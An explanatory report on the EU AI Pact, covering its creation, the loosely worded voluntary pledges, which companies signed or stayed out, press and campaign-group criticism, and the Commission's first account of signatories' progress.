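# Reception and criticism of the EU AI Pact: were its voluntary pledges useful, and were they kept?

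## What the AI Pact is and why it was created

The EU AI Pact is a voluntary scheme of the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union. It is meant to help companies and other organisations prepare for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were due to apply only one, two or three years later. Companies that sign the Pact's pledges promise to start on some of those duties early. The Commission states on its page about the Pact that the pledges are not legally binding. The Commission's AI Office, which also helps enforce the Act, runs the scheme.

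### The gap in the timetable

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four groups by the risk they pose, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. It bans a few practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet requirements that include risk management, automatic logs, good data and human oversight. Transparency rules cover systems such as chatbots, which must make clear to people that they are not talking to a human. The Act imposes no duties on the remaining systems, which make up about 85% of all AI systems by an estimate from the time of drafting.

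EU lawmakers gave companies time to adapt by staggering the dates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* originally looked like this:

| Date | What was due to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the bans, and the duty of AI literacy (staff who use AI should understand it and its risks) |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots; deadline for member states to name their authorities and set penalties |
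| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest: high-risk systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, the transparency rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk AI inside products that EU law already regulates |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later moved the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028, but companies had the original calendar when they decided whether to sign.

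In the autumn of 2024, a company that sold recruitment software could read its future duties in the EU's Official Journal, but no authority could enforce the most demanding of them for nearly two years. The Commission created the Pact to address that gap. A company that leaves the work to the last months may have to rebuild systems and train staff all at once, and in the meantime the public goes without the protection the law is supposed to give.

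*Recital 178* of the Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles of an EU law, encourages providers of high-risk systems to comply voluntarily during the transitional period. The Pact is broader because it also includes deployers.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines those terms. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In an example from the European Commission's *To whom does the AI Act apply?* (2023), the firm that develops a tool for screening CVs is a provider, and a bank that buys the tool is a deployer.

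The tool is a high-risk AI system, a class with two parts. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page mentions CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples. The second is AI in products already covered by EU product law, such as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery.

It is not always obvious whether a system is high-risk. In its worked examples for recruitment, the European Commission counts a tool that scores candidates and gives the recruiter a "top 5" as high-risk, even if the recruiter can overrule it, because the ranking is a primary input to the decision. A tool that only finds free interview slots is not high-risk, even if the same department uses it for the same candidates. A large employer with dozens of such tools therefore has to assess them one at a time, which is one of the things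 signatories of the Pact promise to do.

### From announcement to first signatures

Thierry Breton, then the European Commissioner for the internal market, announced the Pact in May 2023 after meeting Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, in Brussels. The AI Act was still a draft. The Commission had proposed it in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and legislators were amending it to deal with the large models behind such chatbots. Breton said that he and Pichai had agreed not to wait for the law to become applicable, and that the Pact would involve "all major" AI companies from inside and outside Europe (Liboreiro, 2023, *'We can't afford to wait'*).

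Breton's plan sounded fairly ambitious. He told a European Parliament committee that an interim rulebook with the "broad outlines" of the Act could provide "some elements of protection". He gave the labelling of AI systems as an example, and he wanted to be "quite firm" on certain elements that would need supervision. Liboreiro was doubtful from the start, and wrote that the Pact's voluntary nature would inevitably limit its reach and effectiveness. On the day of Breton's announcement, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Reuters that the company might pull out of Europe if it could not comply with the Act.

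The Commission opened a call for interest in November 2023, at a meeting of the European AI Alliance, as the consultancy Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023) noted. The text of the call, the European Commission's *AI Pact*, still had some of Breton's urgency. It referred to the rapid spread of generative AI and called further action urgent, but most of it was about preparation. Companies would make "declarations of engagement" describing what they were doing or planned to do to meet particular requirements of the Act, and they could set themselves targets that rose in stages. The Commission would collect and publish the pledges. In return, it offered companies visibility, more credibility for their safeguards and a "first-mover advantage".

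Over 550 organisations expressed interest. Doing so did not commit them to anything, so the number is better evidence of curiosity about the Act than of willingness to apply it early.

Progress was slow after that. On 6 May 2024, with European elections approaching, the Commission published more detail. According to the law firm Covington, the AI Office would oversee the scheme, and companies that made pledges would report regularly on their progress. Workshops on a first draft of the pledges were to follow in June and July. But on 8 July, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU initiative to anticipate compliance with upcoming AI rules struggles* that the Commission had postponed everything to the autumn, with no set timeline, because of more urgent matters.

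The delay was shorter than that. On 22 July the Commission promoted the Pact again and asked for comments on draft commitments, according to Privacy World, a law firm's blog. The draft had one part for all participants, one for organisations that develop AI systems and one for those that deploy them. Organisations had until 21 August to comment, a workshop was to follow on 4 September, and the Commission hoped for its first signatories by October. *700 companies keen to join Pact to prepare for AI law* (Kroet, 2024) cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that the number of interested companies had risen to about 700 by the day the Act entered into force. The spokesperson also said the September workshop would discuss a new draft with a broader scope.

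Companies that were going to sign the pledges helped shape them. The European Commission says that the AI Office wrote the first version, interested parties in the Pact's network commented on it, and the final version reflects their comments. This is normal for a voluntary scheme, which needs willing participants, but it also meant that the pledges could not be much more demanding than their signatories would accept.

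Breton resigned before the public signing, after a clash with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. His resignation took effect on 16 September 2024, as the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the non-replacement of a Member of the Commission* (2024) records. On the same day, Table.Media's *AI Pact* (2024) reported that almost 100 companies had already signed, though the Commission would not yet name them. The signing took place on 25 September. The European Commission's press release, *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), gave only a round number, but Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* put the total at 115, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI but not Meta or the French developer Mistral.

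The first company signatures became public sixteen months after Breton said that Europe could not afford to wait. By then the AI Act was already law, so the period that had worried him in 2023 was over. The Pact could cover only the time between the law's entry into force and the dates when its duties would apply. Its purpose had also narrowed. Breton had talked of protecting the public, while the Commission now describes the Pact as help for organisations that need to plan ahead. Anyone who judges the Pact has to choose between these two standards, and the second is much easier to meet.

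### Two pillars and two very different numbers

The Pact has two parts, which the Commission calls pillars. Pillar I is an information network that any organisation can join, including charities, universities and public bodies. The AI Office holds webinars on what the Act requires and learns where members are having trouble, and members can share their own methods and internal policies. Organisations in this network are members of the Pact even if they have made no pledges.

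Pillar II is the set of pledges for companies that provide or deploy AI systems. The Commission calls the signatories "pledgers". Each signatory makes three core commitments: to adopt an AI governance strategy, to identify which of its systems are likely to count as high-risk, and to promote AI literacy among its staff. More than half have added optional commitments on matters such as human oversight, risk mitigation and labelling AI-generated content. According to Privacy World, the Commission's plans for this pillar in July 2024 included "monitoring schemes" and a communication strategy to advertise the pledges.

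Some of the core commitments preceded the legal requirements by much longer than others. AI literacy became a legal duty on 2 February 2025, little more than four months after the first companies signed, so they would soon have had to do that work anyway. The high-risk rules were at least 22 months away on the original timetable, so an early start on mapping high-risk systems could make more of a difference.

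Press accounts tend to conflate the Pact's members with its signatories, a much smaller group. In December 2025 the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) counted 3,265 companies and organisations in the Pact and "more than 230" that had made pledges, or about one signatory for every fourteen members. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Over 100 Companies Sign EU AI Pact*, puts the number of signatories at over 300 by the middle of that year, well above the Commission's later figure. The earlier totals of 550 and 700 counted organisations that had shown interest before there was a final text to sign.

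The number of signatories is the relevant one for judging whether companies kept their promises, and it is easier to check because the Commission publishes the names. It roughly doubled in the fifteen months after the first signing. According to the European Commission, 63% of signatories are based in the EU, 23% in the United States and 14% elsewhere. Also, 63% are both providers and deployers, 18% are only deployers and 14% are only providers. The remaining 5% are neither, according to a note to the Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, even though the pledges are aimed at providers and deployers.

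Software companies make up 37% of the Pact's signatories, IT services 19%, and cloud and telecommunications companies 13%, so more than two thirds come from the technology industry. Industrial and energy companies account for another 12%, and banks, hospitals, retailers and all others for the remaining 19%. The AI Act will apply to many organisations in this last group mainly as users of software that others have built, like the bank with its CV-screening tool, and few of them have signed.

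Critics of the Pact say it gives companies publicity, through a place on a Commission list, in exchange for promises that nobody can enforce. Its defenders answer that the AI Act will bind these companies anyway, and that a pledge is useful if it gets them to start the work sooner.

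## What the wording of the pledges requires

The AI Office (2024) introduced its short list of commitments with wording that matters as much as the list. Signatories "agree to make best efforts to meet or contribute to" the three core commitments. The governance strategy should "foster the uptake of AI in the organisation" and help it "work towards" compliance with the Act. Companies need to map their high-risk systems only "to the extent feasible". The literacy commitment covers staff and others who handle AI systems on the company's behalf.

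No court will decide whether a signatory made its "best efforts", because the pledges are not legally binding. In a contract, the phrase can be a demanding standard, because a court may have to rule on whether a company met it. The words "contribute to" reasonably allow for a company that resells another firm's image generator and may be unable to add a watermark itself. The AI Office lets companies in that position promise to help as best they can. But the words cover every signatory, including those that could fulfil the pledge on their own.

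### The optional commitments

Companies can choose from ten additional commitments for developers and seven for deployers. They may sign all, some or none of them, and add more later.

The commitment on reducing risks has the most qualifiers. A developer that signs it promises to have policies and processes "aimed at mitigating" the risks of "relevant" systems. The developer has only to make best efforts to meet this promise, or contribute to meeting it, where this is relevant in light of future obligations. The words "to the extent feasible" apply to the promise twice, once in the introduction to the developers' list and again in the commitment itself.

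The table groups the seventeen commitments by subject. The AI Office cited no articles of the Act beside them, so the matches are approximate.

| Commitment | Who can sign it | Nearest article of the Act | Who might notice a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processes to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Developers | 9 | Staff |
| Policies and processes to reduce risks | Developers | 9 | Staff |
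| Policies for good training and testing data | Developers | 10 | Staff |
| Logs that make a system traceable | Developers | 12 | Business customers |
| Information on proper use, limits and risks | Developers | 13 | Business customers |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems | Both | 14 and 26 | Business customers, staff |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | Both | 50(1) | Anyone who uses it |
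| Detectable marks in AI-generated content | Developers | 50(2) | Anyone with the right software |
| Labels on deepfakes and similar content | Both (developers supply the means) | 50(4) | Viewers who learn where it came from |
| Labels on AI-written text about public matters | Both (developers supply the means) | 50(4) | Few people, as text with human review and an editor is exempt |
| Mapping of risks to people's fundamental rights | Deployers | 27 | Staff |
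| Explanations of AI-assisted decisions that harm someone | Deployers | 26(11) and 86 | The person affected |
| Notice to workers and their representatives | Deployers | 26(7) | Workers |

In a few places, the commitments may be broader than the law. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows that employers must inform workers about high-risk systems, while the pledge refers to "relevant" systems, a term the AI Office did not define. But no commitment covers accuracy or cybersecurity, which the Act requires of high-risk systems, or the technical documentation that an inspector would want to see.

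The AI Office also left general-purpose AI models out of the pledges because, according to a footnote, the Codes of Practice would mostly deal with them. The pledges signed by OpenAI and Google therefore covered products such as chatbots but not the underlying models, the technology that had worried legislators in 2023.

The pledges that are easiest to check are all optional. Anyone can open a company's chatbot and see whether it identifies itself as AI, and a researcher can search a generated image for hidden marks. But an outsider would first have to know which optional pledges the company had signed, and the European Commission's Pact page lists only the signatories' names.

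### A company that ranks job applicants

Suppose a small company sells a high-risk "top 5" tool, which scores job candidates for a recruiter. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance warns that such a tool could rank candidates of a certain gender or with disabilities lower.

The company signs the three core commitments and takes sensible steps to meet them, none of which changes its software. It writes a strategy for using more AI and preparing for the Act. Mapping its high-risk systems takes an afternoon, because it has one product and the Act names that kind of product as high-risk. A bank with two hundred tools would have far more to do. The company then gives its staff a course on AI.

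Once the high-risk rules apply to the product, the Act will require much more. The company will have to manage the risk of unfair rankings, check its training data, build in logs and human oversight, and give employers proper instructions. Under Article 16, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, it must also put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it, draw up an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register. Employers that buy the software have duties too, including telling people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*.

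A rejected applicant could not tell whether the company had kept its three promises, because it has not agreed to publish its strategy, map or training records. Even a former employee with all the files might struggle to prove a breach unless the company had done nothing, since a one-page strategy would still count and an incomplete map may have been all that was "feasible".

The company can choose whether to also sign the developers' commitments on data, logging and human oversight. If it does, its pledges start to affect the product, and a customer could at least see whether the software keeps logs and lets a recruiter overrule it.

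### Summaries that were firmer than the text

Several published summaries make the pledges sound stricter than they are. On its Pact page, the European Commission omits "to the extent feasible" from the mapping commitment. It also adds the aim of "ensuring ethical and responsible AI development" to the literacy commitment, although the pledge text contains no such promise. In its later account of the signatories' achievements, the Commission calls the core commitments "mandatory". Pingen (2024) likewise wrote in a legal journal note, *Over 100 Companies Commit to EU AI Pact*, that the Pact "requires" companies to focus on the three areas.

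Bustamante (2024), in *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact*, went much further, listing requirements that the pledges do not contain. In this note for the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, Bustamante wrote that signatories would have to prohibit biometric systems that sort people by religion, race or sexual orientation, prohibit systems that build facial-recognition databases by scraping images, and respect copyright in training data. The bans come from Article 5 of the Act, which binds companies whether or not they signed. The copyright rules concern general-purpose models, which the AI Office had left out. A reader of the note could easily think that Meta had refused to give up facial scraping, when it had only declined to sign the commitments described above.

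Whittaker's *EU AI Pact*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, stayed closest to the original wording and kept most of the qualifiers. It also noted, usefully for companies outside the Pact, that the commitments indicate how the AI Office expects organisations to comply. Its one error is to say that the softer promise to "contribute" is for companies that are able to meet the commitments, when the AI Office meant it for those that are not.

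### Whether the pledges were diluted

Accounts of the July 2024 draft only partly support the journalist Luca Bertuzzi's description of the pledges as "significantly diluted". The draft that Privacy World summarised had the same three core commitments and the same split between developers and deployers as the final text. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2024) lists additional pledges on risk assessment, data quality, transparency and human oversight, and the final text covers all four subjects.

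If the commitments themselves were diluted, the change would have to be in the qualifiers. Neither law firm mentions "best efforts" or "to the extent feasible" when describing the draft, but this is weak evidence that the draft lacked them, since summaries of the final text often omit them too. Simmons & Simmons give one core commitment as "compliance with the EU rulebook", which sounds much stronger than working towards future compliance, but their one-line summary may not follow the draft's wording.

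The Commission's plans for the pledges provide better evidence, and compared with them the final text can fairly be called "significantly diluted". In July 2024, according to Privacy World, each pledge was to contain concrete actions and a timeline for adopting them. The final text sets no timetable for any commitment, and it gives companies "the opportunity" to tell the public "in general terms" how they intend to proceed. The Commission still describes the pledges on its website as including a timeline.

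### One report and no audit

In the final sentence of the pledge text, signatories consent to the AI Office publishing their commitments "and to report on the outcome of the implementation" twelve months later. It is unclear from the grammar whether the company or the AI Office has to report, but the Commission has treated reporting as the companies' job. In August 2024 the newsletter Data Phoenix had still expected signatories to report regularly.

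The AI Office did not specify what a report must contain. It set no measure of success, such as the share of staff trained or the number of systems checked, and no baseline, so a company that had adopted a governance strategy in 2023 could claim success on the day it signed. Nobody audits the reports, and companies that ignore their pledges face no penalty, as TechRadar's *Some of the world's biggest tech firms have signed up* pointed out.

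The Commission went ahead with the communication strategy it had planned in July 2024, adding a video of testimonials and an anniversary page about signatories' progress after the signing event. Its current description of the Pact does not mention the "monitoring schemes" from the same plan. The Commission offers workshops for companies and says that signatories "have been invited" to report publicly at an event on 15 December 2025. An invitation is weaker than the consent signatories had already given. The critics are right that the monitoring the Commission planned has shrunk, judging by its public account, to companies reporting on themselves.

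### The argument that the fines come later

Defenders of the Pact have a serious answer to these complaints. The Act has its own inspectors and fines. Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, a vendor's guide, puts the fines at up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover for breaches of the high-risk rules. Penalties in a voluntary scheme would mainly scare companies away, especially small ones without lawyers to vet every promise. Companies also could not have promised anything very exact in 2024, because the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that delays to the standards helped cause the postponement of the rules.

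A company can start an inventory of its systems without any of this. The work is slow and dull, and every later step depends on it. On this view, "to the extent feasible" is honest wording, because a company cannot know how hard the search will be until it begins. According to Eunews, the Commission made a short version of this argument when it said that the Pact helps companies plan work they will have to do anyway.

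This is convincing for the inventory, at least in a large organisation, and it works fairly well for the transparency commitments. Legislators postponed other duties but not the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. That duty took effect on 2 August 2026, about 22 months after the first signing. The duty to mark AI-generated content began on the same day for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for older ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Companies that pledged these measures in 2024 had a real chance to adopt them early, and the law followed more or less on schedule.

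The Pact was supposed to add only an early start on compliance, but the fines punish companies for breaking the Act, and starting late does not break it. A company that signs the Pact, does nothing for two years and then rushes to comply has broken its pledge without penalty.

The threat of fines for high-risk systems has also become more remote, because legislators postponed the rules for recruitment software by sixteen months. According to Orrick, the rules will apply to systems placed on the market before the new date only if companies substantially modify them afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if one unit was lawfully marketed before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, provided that the design stays the same.

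The company with the ranking tool could therefore keep selling its old version to private employers after 2027 without a conformity assessment. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.) Software rarely stays unchanged for long, so many products will lose this exemption. But while a product is exempt, the company cannot be fined under the high-risk rules for failing to do what it pledged, so the argument that the law will enforce the pledge fails.

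### What the literacy pledge added

The literacy commitment is the hardest to defend as an early start. It closely follows Article 4 of the Act, including the list of things a company should take into account, such as its staff's technical knowledge and the context in which they use AI. But the original article, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of literacy, while signatories of the Pact promised only to "promote" it.

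Under the pledge text, each commitment also lasts only until the matching provision of the Act applies. The literacy pledge therefore expired in February 2025, long before any signatory's report was due. Companies that joined later were promising less on literacy than the law already required of them.

The pledge could still have been of some use to the public before the legal duty was enforced. According to AISO, which sells AI training, the rules on supervision and enforcement applied only from August 2026. For the eighteen months before that, no authority was enforcing the duty under the Act, so a detailed public report from a signatory would have been one of the few ways to learn what that company was doing to comply.

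Legislators have since relaxed the law's literacy duty, which is now about as demanding as the pledge signatories made in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission, which had asked companies for that pledge, proposed removing their direct duty. Parliament insisted on keeping it in a softer form, as Cuatrecasas recounts. The 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council requires companies to take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators cited the burden on smaller enterprises.

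## How companies, journalists and campaigners responded

The Commission published its first list of signatories on 25 September 2024. Most counts put it at 115 names, though Silicon Republic's *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* gave 116. The list included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Airbus, Porsche, SAP and several of Europe's largest telephone companies. Meta, Apple, Mistral, Anthropic and TikTok were not on it, and many of that week's headlines were about Meta and Apple.

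In *Preparing for AI Act*, the German technology site heise online focused more on two companies that had signed. It found OpenAI's signature surprising because Sam Altman had warned loudly against overregulation the year before. It also singled out Palantir, an American data company it called controversial. The AI Act bans some forms of surveillance, but neither company had to give up a product to sign.

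### Why some companies stayed out

Meta gave the fullest explanation for not signing. Bloomberg's *Meta Spurns EU’s Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* (2024) reports that the day before the signing, Meta said it was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time" and could join later. *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* (Cuthbertson, 2024) quotes a longer version of the statement, in which Meta added that the EU would "miss out on this once-in-a-generation opportunity" if it lost sight of AI's potential for innovation. Earlier that year, Meta had paused the launch of its AI assistant in Europe because of a dispute with the Irish data protection authority over using people's data to train its models.

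Meta's practical reason is a bit odd if taken literally. Mapping high-risk systems and training staff are compliance work, so a company already busy with it would have had little extra to do. Signing would have added a public promise and a report a year later. A company in a dispute with a European regulator might well not want either, although Meta did not say so. Meta and the other four had still not joined by July 2026, judging by the signatory list on the European Commission's Pact page.

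When AppleInsider reported on the signing, Apple had given no reason for its absence. 9to5Mac's *Apple rejects new AI pact in EU* linked the absence to Apple's wider disputes with EU regulators, but this was a guess. Bustamante described Apple, Meta and X as sceptical about the EU's new AI laws. The second half of Meta's statement gives that description some support, but Apple's silence isn't evidence of scepticism.

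The only explanation for Mistral's and Anthropic's absence comes from an outsider, Bertuzzi, who suggested that they stayed away because they make general-purpose models, which the pledges do not cover. That can't be the full explanation, because other model developers joined. Germany's Aleph Alpha signed at the launch, Canada's Cohere is on the current list, and OpenAI and Google also joined. Mistral and Anthropic also offer chatbots, which the optional transparency commitments do cover, and they could have pledged to train their staff. It is more plausible that the Pact had less to offer them because most of the work they faced under the Act concerned their models, and the Pact helped only with the rest.

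### What signatories said they would gain

In their launch statements, companies talked about their values and said little about any benefit they expected. Sandro Gianella, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe and the Middle East, said the company was proud to support priorities that matched its mission. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, said it was joining because its "values and ongoing efforts" already matched the Act's aims. Both statements appear in Kroet's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories*. Salesforce, a business software company, went further than the core commitments require when it spoke of ensuring that its systems "meet the highest standards of trust" (Capacity, *Tech giants join 100+ companies signing voluntary EU AI Pact*, 2024).

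Snap's reference to "ongoing efforts" is the most informative of these. If a company signs because it is already doing the work, it gets recognition, but the Pact has not caused it to do anything new.

The Commission offered companies visibility and credibility from the start, and its Pact page also lists a chance to test their solutions with others. The visibility is good advertising for signatories that help other businesses obey the AI Act. These include Credo AI, Saidot and Modulos, which sell software for managing AI compliance, as well as law firms, consultancies and the testing company DEKRA. Being on the list may also be a sign of real expertise, so these companies are poor evidence either that the Pact is publicity or that it changed behaviour.

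heise online mentioned a less flattering motive: companies often join self-regulation schemes to avoid stricter rules and sanctions. In September 2024 this seemed a poor fit, because the stricter rules were already law. It looks less far-fetched since the European Commission listed, among the Pact's main achievements, that feedback on implementation had informed the Digital Omnibus, its November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act. Participants evidently had a channel through which to tell the Commission which rules were causing trouble. But the Commission did not credit the feedback to signatories in particular, and members of the information network could use the same channel without pledging anything. So the Commission's claim shows that taking part could bring some influence over the law, but it is not evidence that anyone signed in order to weaken it.

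### OpenAI's notice

OpenAI is a useful case because it published a notice about its pledges, which it added to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide it had put out two months earlier. It announced that it had signed the three core commitments and mentioned none of the optional ones. It then set out the three commitments almost exactly as the AI Office had written them, including the phrase "to the extent feasible". (It left out the introductory promise of "best efforts", which makes its version slightly firmer than the original.)

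OpenAI added two sentences of its own, saying that literacy, adoption and governance were the right priorities for spreading the gains from AI and that they fitted the company's mission. It gave no date for the governance strategy and did not say which products it would examine for high-risk uses. The pledge text did not require these details, so omitting them broke no promise, but a customer would have learned from the notice only that OpenAI approved of the Pact, not what it was going to do.

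In the guide, OpenAI also advised readers to begin by classifying their own AI systems, which is more or less what it later pledged to do itself under the mapping commitment. It explained that a customer who builds one of its models into a product can become the provider of that product under the Act. For example, if a recruitment firm uses an OpenAI model to rank job applicants and sells the tool under its own name, the firm would normally bear the main duties for that tool. Even a complete map of OpenAI's own systems could therefore leave out many of the high-risk uses of its technology.

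In the same guide, OpenAI said it contributed to authenticity standards, which help people tell where a piece of content came from. Marking AI-generated content was one of the optional commitments, but OpenAI had announced no pledge on that subject, so a count of its pledges would not have included this work.

OpenAI added a longer update to the guide in July 2025, when it decided to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. This time it explained that it was signing to demonstrate compliance with its duties under the Act. The update also referred readers to public documents, including OpenAI's safety framework and the reports it publishes with major models, but did not mention the Pact.

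### Press verdicts and the Commission's reply

In the best-known press judgement, Pieter Haeck and Mathieu Pollet of Politico wrote that the Pact had got off to a "rocky start" because Meta and Apple had passed on it. 9to5Mac quoted the passage, and Gao and Li, in *Apple, Meta yet to sign on EU's AI Pact*, described a "bumpy start" and cited Politico, so these verdicts should count as roughly one. Gao and Li also wrote that the missing companies and the non-binding form had "raised concerns" about the Pact's effectiveness, but they did not name anyone who was concerned.

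Morucci (2024) wrote in *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI*, an article for the news site Eunews, that the absence of Meta, Apple and Mistral "does not bode well" for the effectiveness of European standards. This doesn't directly follow, because a company can decline a voluntary pledge and still obey the law, and Morucci noted that all companies would have to comply once the rules applied. The absences were a better sign of how little the Commission could offer companies in return for signing.

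heise online raised a different doubt. The Pact had been Thierry Breton's flagship project, and after his resignation it was unclear whether the next Commission would care much about it. That fear proved exaggerated. The Commission kept the scheme going, and by December 2025 the European Commission was holding it up as a success.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, did not criticise the absentees when asked about them. Bustamante quotes him as saying that the Commission urged all companies to sign, that more would do so in time, and that private companies were "entitled to make their own decisions". More companies did sign later, though not the best-known absentees.

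The Commission's other argument, that the Pact helps companies plan work they must do anyway, depends on the Act eventually binding every company, as does Meta's excuse for not signing. The Commission saw this as a reason to sign and start early, while Meta saw it as a reason to skip the pledge and work on complying with the law. Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on whether a public promise makes a company start sooner than it otherwise would. The launch coverage could not settle that, since it was mostly about which companies had signed. Meta's signature would have made the Pact look more successful without making any pledge stricter, and the same is true of the growing number of signatories that the Commission often cites.

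### Campaign groups and the Pact

Campaign groups have made few direct comments on the Pact. The clearest is from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, in *Byte by byte* (2023), a long report on how technology companies had lobbied over the rules for large AI models. In one sentence of the report, the group described the Pact as a "non-enforcable commitment to self-regulate" until the Act took effect.

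Industry lobbying over the law explains why the group was suspicious. It listed Sundar Pichai's meeting with Breton among several visits by technology executives who were, in its view, trying to weaken the law. It counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, told the group that Microsoft staff had pushed for voluntary rather than mandatory commitments when she met them in March 2023. Breton announced a voluntary scheme two months later. This does not show that Microsoft's lobbying led to the Pact, but a campaigner could reasonably worry in 2023 that voluntary promises would replace binding rules.

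The pledges did not replace binding rules, because legislators adopted the Act with duties for general-purpose models in it. Corporate Europe Observatory was right that nobody would be able to enforce the pledges. However, it made this criticism about ten months before the AI Office published the final pledges, so it was judging Breton's plan rather than the text that companies signed.

Statements about the Pact by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, or by the campaign group Access Now are hard to find. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) opposed changes to the law and noted that civil society had long criticised industry's influence over the technical standards and the Code of Practice. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German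 group LobbyControl had accused large technology companies of lobbying to weaken the Code. These criticisms were not aimed at the Pact. Comment on the Pact is probably scarce because campaigners with limited staff concentrated on texts with legal consequences.

### What the Code of Practice reveals about signing

The Code of Practice gives a way to test what a company's absence from the Pact means. Independent experts drafted it for the makers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to the most advanced models. Like the Pact, it is voluntary, but companies can also use it to show that they meet their duties under the Act, which they cannot do with the Pact. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promises companies that follow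 the Code less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were also expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

The Commission's two lists of signatories look like this for some of the companies discussed so far, plus Elon Musk's company xAI:

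| Company | AI Pact, July 2026 | Code of Practice, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Aleph Alpha, Cohere | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic, Mistral | Absent | Signed |
| xAI | Absent | Signed the safety and security chapter only |
| Apple, Meta, TikTok | Absent | Absent |
| Airbus, Palantir, Porsche | Signed | Absent |

Only providers of general-purpose models can sign the Code, so a company that hasn't signed has not necessarily refused. A carmaker like Porsche would normally have no reason to sign.

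Anthropic and Mistral did not join the Pact but signed the Code, so they evidently had no objection in principle to voluntary commitments under the AI Act. Twelve of the 21 companies that had signed the whole Code by September 2026 do not appear on the Commission's list for the Pact. Some of these are small developers that may never have considered joining, but the pattern fits the weaker version of Bertuzzi's theory, that the Pact had little to offer companies whose main business is AI models.

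It also fits another explanation: companies sign when they get something for it. The Code offered a legal advantage, while the Pact offered mostly good publicity. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because the Code differs from the Pact both in what it covers and in what it offers. Companies deciding about the Pact in September 2024 were also under much less time pressure than those deciding about the Code. The Commission announced the first Code signatories on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so by then companies needed some way of complying.

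Meta refused the Code as well, and much more bluntly. It claimed that the Code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong" path on AI, as Kroet (2025) reported. This was an objection to the Code itself, whereas in 2024 Meta did not object to anything in the pledges. Meta may still never have been willing to join the Pact, and the warning about innovation in its earlier statement supports that reading.

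Whether a company signed the Pact does not show how well it complies with the AI Act, which applies to Meta and Apple, which did not sign, exactly as it applies to Google, which did. A company may have mapped all its AI systems and still stayed out, because it saw no point in announcing the work or because its lawyers advised against public promises that the law did not yet require. The pledges were also worded loosely enough that a company could have signed after doing very little. Signing and compliance are separate under the Code too. xAI signed only one of its three chapters, and the Commission said the company must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other adequate means.

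Signatories may still be better prepared than other companies on average. That would be unsurprising even if the Pact had no effect, since a company that has already done much of the work, as Snap suggested it had, risks little by signing. To prove that the pledges made a difference, signatories would have to show that they did something they would not have done, or not so soon, without the Pact. Reporting a year later that they have a governance strategy and train their staff is not enough to show this.

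## Whether signatories kept their pledges

The European Commission has published one general account of what signatories did. On 15 December 2025, the day the AI Office held an event in Brussels for the Pact's first anniversary, it announced that it had received 105 reports from signatories. It said that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments and that more than half had gone further. It reported strong progress on AI literacy, where companies had run awareness campaigns, set up tailored training and written guidelines for everyday use of AI.

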